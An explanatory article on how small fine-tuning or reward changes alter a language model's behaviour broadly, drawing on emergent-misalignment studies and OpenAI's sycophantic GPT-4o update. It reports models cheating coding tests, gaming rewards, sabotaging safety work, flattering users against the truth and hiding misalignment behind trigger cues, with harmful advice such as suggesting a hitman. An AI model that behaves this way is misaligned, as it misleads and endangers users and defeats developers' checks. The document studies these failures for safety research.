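# How small training changes alter a whole AI model, and the case for measuring it before release

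## What is a small training intervention, and what would a system-wide effect be?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. What a model writes depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. Developers keep training the model after releasing the assistant, for example to improve the code it writes or make its tone warmer, and each revision changes the parameters again.

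Many revisions are narrow, aimed at one task, topic, style or reward, but they sometimes change much more than the targeted behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and got harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Generalisation is the broader term for behaviour carrying over from training examples to inputs unlike them. Developers depend on it because no training set covers everything users ask, but they do not choose what carries over.

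### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each next token. After each batch, they slightly adjust the parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of this work for its open model Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Predicting text well requires many other abilities. For example, a model cannot reliably continue a worked multiplication without some grasp of how to multiply.

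The resulting model continues documents, which makes it an awkward assistant. Post-training, meaning all later training, turns it into a usable one. Developers usually start by collecting prompts with good responses and fine-tuning the model to predict those responses token by token, as before. The 32-billion-parameter "thinking" version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million such examples covering mathematics, code, chat and safety, along with 290 prompts about the model's own identity. It was then trained by preference tuning on 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Preference tuning raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

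Reinforcement learning comes last, and it needs no model answers to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. In Olmo 3's version a response counts as good by the margin by which it beats the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ out of $G$. For mathematics the reward comes from a comparison with the known answer, for code from running tests, and for open-ended chat from a second language model that grades the response between 0 and 1. Commercial developers mix more signals than this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations, and notes that the relative weights of the signals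 shape the behaviour that comes out.

All these stages adjust the same parameters. Olmo 3 is a "dense" model, so nearly every parameter takes part in producing every token, whatever the subject. A developer who wants better answers about cooking has no separate set of cooking parameters to adjust. Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their parameters for each token, but they too share parameters across tasks.

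### Small in what respect?

"Small" can refer to the number of examples or to the breadth of their subject. The 6,000 pieces of insecure code are few in number, with about one for every 375 examples in the separate set used to fine-tune Olmo 3. A large set can still be narrow in subject, like the roughly 753,000 examples in Olmo 3's set that came from a single source of mathematics problems.

The size of a training intervention can also be measured by the computation it uses. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded the processor time for each stage of Olmo 3. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1,050,287 GPU-hours. The instruction fine-tuning that helped make it a chat assistant took 647, or about 0.06% as much. Reinforcement learning for the thinking version, which is also post-training, took about 95,900 GPU-hours, or roughly 9% of the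 pretraining figure. Most of that time was spent generating the long responses that the scoring needs.

Then there is the number of parameters that change. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices that multiply the numbers passing through the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, leaves each original matrix $W$ frozen and trains a small add-on made of two thin matrices:

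$$W' = W + BA$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrix $W$ and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$ (leaving out a constant scaling factor). If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it contains $mn$ numbers, while the add-on contains only $r(m+n)$, where the developer chooses the rank $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, the developer trains 8,192 numbers and leaves 16.8 million frozen. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

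The low parameter count limits how much an add-on can store, but not where it acts. At rank 1, an input $x$ that used to produce $Wx$ now produces $Wx + b(a \cdot x)$. The model adds the same vector $b$ every time, in an amount that depends on the input, and nothing in the formula confines this to inputs from the training topic. Such an add-on can also be strong enough to matter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics to an 8-billion-parameter model, and a rank-1 add-on of 3 million parameters did as well as retraining all of the model's parameters.

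Finally, a change can be small because it adds only one reward to many existing ones. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 1 and a developer adds another with a weight of 0.25. The main reward's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80% on every prompt that both rewards score, whatever the prompt is about. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth.

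These measures come apart easily. A reward with a low weight may act on millions of responses, and 6,000 examples may retrain every parameter.

### Measuring a cross-domain shift

Call inputs of the kind used in the training in-domain, and all others out-of-domain. A cross-domain shift is then the difference between two models' rates of some behaviour on out-of-domain inputs:

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{new model}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{old model})$$

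with both models answering the same set of questions from outside the training domain.

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes its assistant on several thousand excellent answers about cooking. The share of cooking questions it answers well rises from 80% to 88%, but the share of medical questions it answers with unsafe advice also rises, from 1 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000, an increase of 3.9 percentage points. If users ask it a million medical questions a day, the number of unsafe answers rises from about 1,000 to about 40,000 a day.

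The company cannot detect any of this from the cookery score, however many cookery questions it asks. A second fine-tuned model could give exactly the same cookery answers but keep the old medical rate of 1 in 1,000, and any score computed from cookery answers would be the same for both models. Adding a few medical questions helps only a little. On a test of 950 cookery and 50 medical questions, the new model gives 76 more good cookery answers and about two fewer good medical ones, so its overall score still rises.

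This definition has two complications. First, a difference between models shows what an intervention did only if nothing else changed, so Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code in nearly the same way, and found no comparable misalignment in them. Second, it can be hard to tell where a domain ends. For example, whether last night's chicken is safe to eat is a question about both cooking and medicine. Similarly, one of Betley and colleagues' models wrote web code that would display the words "join my cult", which could count as either insecure code or emergent misalignment. They tightened their filters and advised caution with the absolute numbers from that experiment.

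### Judges, activations and personas

Researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, to decide which of the thousands of medical answers are unsafe. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and used a similar judge to filter out incoherent ones. The usual figures overstate how well judges agree with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On a standard set of paired answers, the best judges picked the same winner as human experts about 85% of the time, but two raters will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. The same judges had a kappa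 of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with objectively right answers, the best judge reached 0.875.

An imperfect judge can still measure a shift. Suppose it catches every unsafe medical answer in the cookery example but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It would report about 21 unsafe answers per 1,000 before fine-tuning and 59 after. The measured increase would be less than threefold instead of fortyfold, but the difference of 38 per 1,000 would be almost exactly right. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both models, and fine-tuning that changes a model's style may make them differ.

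Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of them for every token, and unlike the parameters, they change with the input. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space track recognisable traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) located these directions by prompting a model to show a trait and then its opposite, averaging the activations over each set of answers, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding this "persona vector" to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. For the four traits studied, post-training seems to have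 adjusted something that had already formed during pretraining.

A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a model shows across topics, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the word has no exact definition, so they specify each persona with a description and a scoring rubric. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that personas originate in pretraining, because a program has to model the people in novels and forum threads to predict the text well. They think post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", but they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. Personas matter for cross-domain shifts because, unlike skills, they are not tied to a particular subject.

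### Forgetting and the removal of refusals

Further training can also weaken abilities a model already has. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that they had already fine-tuned and trained it further on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and its score dropped on every one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA causes less of this forgetting than retraining all the parameters.

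Forgetting would also change the rates, so a difference in rates alone does not distinguish it from a change in how the model uses its knowledge. A knowledge test can help distinguish them. If the cookery model scores as well as before on a medical exam but tells a user to double a dangerous dose, lost knowledge is a poor explanation. Both may occur in the same model.

Anyone with access to fine-tuning can also deliberately remove a model's refusals by training it on examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues compared such models with their own, which were trained on insecure code. The models trained to comply carried out harmful requests but showed no comparable misalignment elsewhere. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, while giving harmful answers to harmless questions. A safety test made up entirely of harmful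 requests would catch the compliant model but could well pass the insecure-code model.

Three questions about cross-domain shifts remain open. How large do they get, in experiments and in released products? Can anyone predict them before the training run? Can a developer detect them in a candidate model, the version it is considering for release, before its users do?

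## How large are the effects in controlled experiments?

Researchers knew before 2025 that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues reported this in a 2024 paper, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), this research showed that even a small amount of harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A user still had to make the harmful request, whereas in the insecure-code experiment the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

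### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues built their 6,000 examples from requests for programming help. They removed every mention of security from the requests and paired each one with code that contained a vulnerability but no comments. In one example, the user wants a function that copies a file. The code copies it, then gives every account on the machine permission to read, alter and run the copy, with no warning to the user.

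GPT-4o rarely wrote such code before this training. Afterwards, as expected, it did so for more than 80% of the coding requests in a held-out validation set. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make a quick buck, and what to do when bored. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time and the fine-tuned version 20% of the time. The fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy, and it advised a user who had had enough of their husband to consider a hitman. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model, while weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini showed much less of the effect.

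Something other than the vulnerabilities could have caused the jump from 0% to 20%, and the two comparisons described earlier address the simplest alternatives. Training on secure code did not erode the assistant's earlier training, so coding practice alone does not explain the jump. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the wider change, so the loss of refusals does not explain it either.

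To test whether the insecure code itself was the cause, Betley and colleagues kept the code but changed the request, so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the eight questions either. The assistant's answers were the same in both datasets, but in the original one it added security holes without telling the user. The researchers therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, and not only the content of what it writes.

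Later work has weakened this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The training had still changed the model, but because the request was open, plain questions did not reveal the change.

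### Evil numbers and the form of the question

The effect can also arise from training data that contains no code. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under a hidden instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then deleted the instruction and kept 14,927 of the resulting sequences for training. The sequences often contain numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Models trained on this data also gave misaligned answers, and did so more often the more a question resembled the training data. The researchers asked their eight questions in three versions: the plain question, the question with a constraint on the answer's format added at the end, and the question with text added at both ends so that it closely resembled the training prompts. Models trained on two control sets of numbers showed zero or near-zero misalignment on all three versions. GPT-4o had produced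 one control set without any hidden instruction and the other when told to be a helpful assistant.

The requested answer format also affects how often models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers. The GPT-4o version gave them more often when asked to reply in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, or as a Python string. Asking for a Python string also brought out misaligned answers in models that had given none to the plain questions.

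Dubiński and colleagues measured how much misalignment a change in the form of a question can hide. They trained models on different mixes of the insecure code and ordinary helpful chat answers, then tested each model with plain questions and again with an instruction to fill in a Python template. On plain questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mix up to 90% insecure code. With the template, its rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. GPT-4.1's rates with the template were 31.2% and 43.3% for the same two mixes.

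The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

A misalignment rate therefore depends on both the model and the form of the question. A developer who tests only plain questions could measure a rate of almost zero for a model that gives misaligned answers a fifth of the time in another setting.

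### When in training the effect appears

If broad misalignment appeared only after a model had learned its narrow task, a developer could stop training between the two. Betley and colleagues looked for such a point in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on either secure or insecure code, with five random seeds for each, and saved a copy every ten training steps. They sampled answers and also computed the probability that each copy assigned to a misaligned choice, which can reveal a drift before it shows up in the answers.

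At first these probabilities changed quickly in both kinds of run. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in the insecure runs but levelled off or fell in the secure runs. The models' coding behaviour had begun to diverge before step 40, and the insecure models kept improving at their task long afterwards. Stopping at step 40 would therefore give a model that has only partly learned what the developer wanted, and training it further brings more misalignment along with more skill. The researchers conclude that early stopping is not a simple remedy. The tendency towards misalignment levelled off after the first pass through the data, so further passes did not make it much worse.

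The same team also tested whether the effect depends on post-training. A model might learn what misbehaviour is while developers train it to avoid misbehaviour, and fine-tuning might then reverse that training. To test this, the team fine-tuned the base version of the Qwen model, which had only been through pretraining. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web application for it to complete. The base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate and those trained on secure code did not, so safety post-training cannot be the sole cause. The rate was higher than for the post-trained model in the same setting, although, as noted earlier, the absolute numbers from this test should be treated with caution.

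### Data with nothing harmful in it

Training data can change a model broadly even when it is merely old-fashioned, not bad in the way insecure code is. In a December 2025 paper, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Jan Betley and a partly different team trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. It began to act as if it were from the 19th century in general, as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts. This is an extreme cross-domain shift, from ornithology to the model's apparent place in history, though nobody would call it misalignment.

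Place names can have a similar effect. One dataset matches numbers with cities, using German names such as "Danzig" for what is now Gdańsk in Poland, but contains no nationalist text. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced the result on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After the training, its outputs included unprompted German nationalism and Nazi-era history.

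Domingues and colleagues list "persona-implying facts", such as biographical details, among the data that have produced emergent misalignment even though each example is innocuous. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a dataset of this type about Hitler. During training, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that presented the behaviour as acceptable. The model then behaved well on ordinary questions, but harmless system prompts that resembled the one from training still triggered the misalignment.

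All these datasets were built by hand. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Their program generated sets of about 150 prompts and answers, trained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, and looked for sets that read like ordinary training data but raised the rate of some unrelated behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. After filtering, they had 6,575 datasets across eight behaviours. The threshold was fairly low, since a dataset qualified if at least three answers showed the behaviour and its rate exceeded the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before this training. The results show that a deliberate search can find many such datasets, but not that an ordinary dataset is likely to be one.

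In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report how often models give misaligned answers after training on odd but harmless data. They repeated two earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences in one and on scatological answers in the other. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after the first and 4.52% after the second. So when another experiment reports 5% misaligned answers after training on bad advice, the badness of the advice may have little to do with the result. Rates of 20% or 50% are much harder to explain this way.

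### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warmer, much as a company might if it wanted a friendlier chatbot. They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 model responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, which had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten conversations. The intervention is narrow only in that it targets style, since the conversations cover many subjects.

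They then tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Starting error rates were between 4% and 35%. The average rise was 7.43 points, and the relative increase averaged 60% across the tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four task averages, so 7.43 is the safer figure for a plain question.

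The size of the effect depends on what the user adds to the question. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"). Admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points, which is a little surprising if one thinks of warmth as a general tendency to please.

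The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and neutral. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Fine-tuning or a change of style alone therefore does not explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. Their shorter answers do not explain it either, because the effect was still 6.99 points after a correction for length.

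On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the training had made the model friendlier without weakening its abilities or safeguards.

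These effects are smaller than those of training on insecure code, and the answers are less shocking. I don't think that makes them less important in practice, because developers want a warmer tone and have no comparable reason to train an assistant on code with hidden vulnerabilities.

### Cheating and good conduct under reinforcement learning

All the experiments described so far used fine-tuning on written examples. In reinforcement learning, the model finds its own way to a high score, sometimes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as a coding test that a program can pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

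In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models factual knowledge about such hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in coding environments from production training that were open to cheating. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work, according to a summary by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. The timing suggests a link between the cheating and the other misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues note that the misalignment survived later training on human feedback in some contexts.

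Learned cheating does not always spread far. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They tested it on two sets of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheat can pass, and on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of programming tasks, but only slightly on the other set and on the writing tasks.

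In another run, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful answers to new disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, while the rate for undisguised requests barely changed. However, they also penalised the model for complying with undisguised requests, which helped to contain the change.

Good conduct can also spread. In a study published in June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote synthetic conversations in which a good answer requires some beneficial trait, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the other 95%. A baseline model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mix.

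The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the regressions were statistically significant. To test how widely the effect generalized, the researchers then confined the 5% to conversations about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for avoiding hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its 3.7-point improvement on a general misalignment test could have been due to chance.

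The conversations alone did not produce these gains. A third model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on the ten evaluations the team compared. The beneficial reward also increased refusals, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Refusing more often can raise a model's safety score without improving its judgment, so the researchers also compared only cases where neither model refused. The model trained with the beneficial reward still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

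### How well do the numbers hold up?

The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. It is not an estimate of how often users would meet a harmful answer. Domingues and colleagues built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out items from the domain of the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets each, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. For each behaviour they divided the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible:

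$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{1 - r_{\text{old}}}$$

A model that deceived in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 20 of the possible 40 percentage points. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) |
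|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The effects vary greatly between models, and model size does not explain the variation. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the method, since most of its layers have an unusual design and the LoRA add-ons left part of each of those layers unchanged.

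The eight original questions are a decent gauge of overall magnitude, since their misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the broader score across the 104 models. But they miss a good deal. The eight open models trained on the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on them, while discrimination shifted by 0.18. That 0.00 is also a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's 20% applies to other models and training recipes. The broader test is unlikely to have provoked the bad behaviour, even though its prompts target specific failings, because models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted.

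The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers repeatedly while varying the judge model, the way of combining scores and the treatment of answers exactly on the threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies that report 4% and 12% may therefore have observed the same level of misalignment. Scoring differences do not explain the gap between 0% and 20%, because one judge scored both models in the same way. Human raters do not seem to be more lenient than LLM judges. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a blinded audit in which human raters found 31.3% of one group of answers misaligned, compared with 27.5% for the LLM judge. Those answers came from models that had seen bad financial advice in the prompt but had not been trained on it, so the audit supports the judge more than it supports any particular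 training result.

A damaged model might also produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for malice. Researchers therefore filter out incoherent answers, but if a quarter of the answers drop out, the rest may not be typical. Ministral-3-14B has both the largest shift in the table and the largest loss of capability, so some of its score may come from incompetence. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability with a much smaller shift, and the GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes matched the original on a test of truthfulness. Damage may inflate some of the numbers, but it does not explain the whole effect.

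The objection about synthetic data is harder to answer because language models wrote at least part of most of the training sets, and their text may carry regularities that human mistakes lack. Betley and colleagues cite one study that used incorrect answers written by people. It found broad misalignment, but unlike in most other results, the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. They leave the question open. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested their model on 16 evaluations based on real production data, and it improved on 14 of them. The average gain on these evaluations was 3.6 points, well below the 9.1 points for the full set, so results on artificial tests may overstate what users would notice.

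Finally, recommending a harmful act, such as hiring a hitman, is different from carrying it out. Betley and colleagues concede that their evaluations may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. They did find a marked difference between the insecure-code models and the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that counts ethical violations in social decisions, but these are still choices in a simulation. The distinction hardly matters for some products, such as those that answer medical questions, because a wrong answer is itself harmful. It matters a lot for agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions in those tasks. Khursheed and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with a rule against causing harm. The trained models still gave no harmful answers to plainly harmful requests,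 but two of the three took harmful actions in simulated agent tasks somewhat more often than the original model.

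## What have checks before release missed in real products?

Most of the experiments above measured the effects of a single change. A company updating an assistant changes many things at once and tests mainly for problems it already expects. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases in which training changed ChatGPT in unintended ways. In one, GPT-4o began to flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In the other, several later models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and finding the cause took months.

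### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after it put GPT-4o into ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated that model for release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

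The updated model did more than pay compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to suspect their combined effect. Several changes can together outweigh a main reward that restrains flattery. In an invented example, the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.2 points toward flattery. The candid answer still scores 0.3 points higher with any one change and 0.1 points higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to make flattery more probable. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would see at most a slight drift toward flattery.

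But OpenAI tested the combined model too, so testing the parts separately cannot be the whole explanation.

### What each check showed

OpenAI first ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had built one in 2022. Their investigation for The New York Times draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

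OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with users trying to cause harm. The company also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI does not report how the April update scored on any of these. The update presumably did well, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that only the candidates with the highest intelligence and safety scores were tried on users. But a good score is little evidence that a model doesn't flatter users. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

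OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

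Thumbs ratings contributed to the reward in training and were also one of the A/B test's measures of success, so the test was not independent of the training. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on those ratings then counts the increase as an improvement. The ratings also record only a user's immediate reaction. A user can press thumbs-up when the model calls a bad business plan brilliant, then lose money on the plan months later. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback.

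The only warning came from staff who talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found that HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results, but they suggest different remedies. OpenAI needed a better measurement if nobody had recognised the problem, but if the tone team had recognised it, the company already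 had the information and needed to give it more weight.

OpenAI's managers had favourable numbers, but testers were uneasy about the update. The managers released it because of the positive signals from users, and OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

### The rollback and the promised changes

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

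The version OpenAI restored had a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to GG, an update from late March. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose it because restoring an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Comparing a candidate model only with the version it would replace can understate how much the model has changed over several updates. Suppose one update raises the share of sycophantic answers from 5% to 15%, and the next raises it to 20%. The second comparison shows a rise of 5 percentage points, although the total rise is 15.

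It also makes the harm from the April update hard to isolate. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Most of these cases probably have little to do with HH, which was in general use for only a few days, but they show why flattery from a chatbot can be a safety problem.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

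- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- For some updates, it would let volunteers try the model before launch.
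- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Most of these address the review of a finished model, but OpenAI also said it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

The episode shows that a model can pass a large developer's whole review and still behave in a way the developer finds unacceptable within days. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, which would have been the direct test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Their account agrees with OpenAI's explanation,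 but it also relies on what OpenAI's staff found.

### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

ChatGPT's creature metaphors did far less damage, and there is better evidence of where they came from. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming, because a single "little goblin" in a metaphor does no harm.

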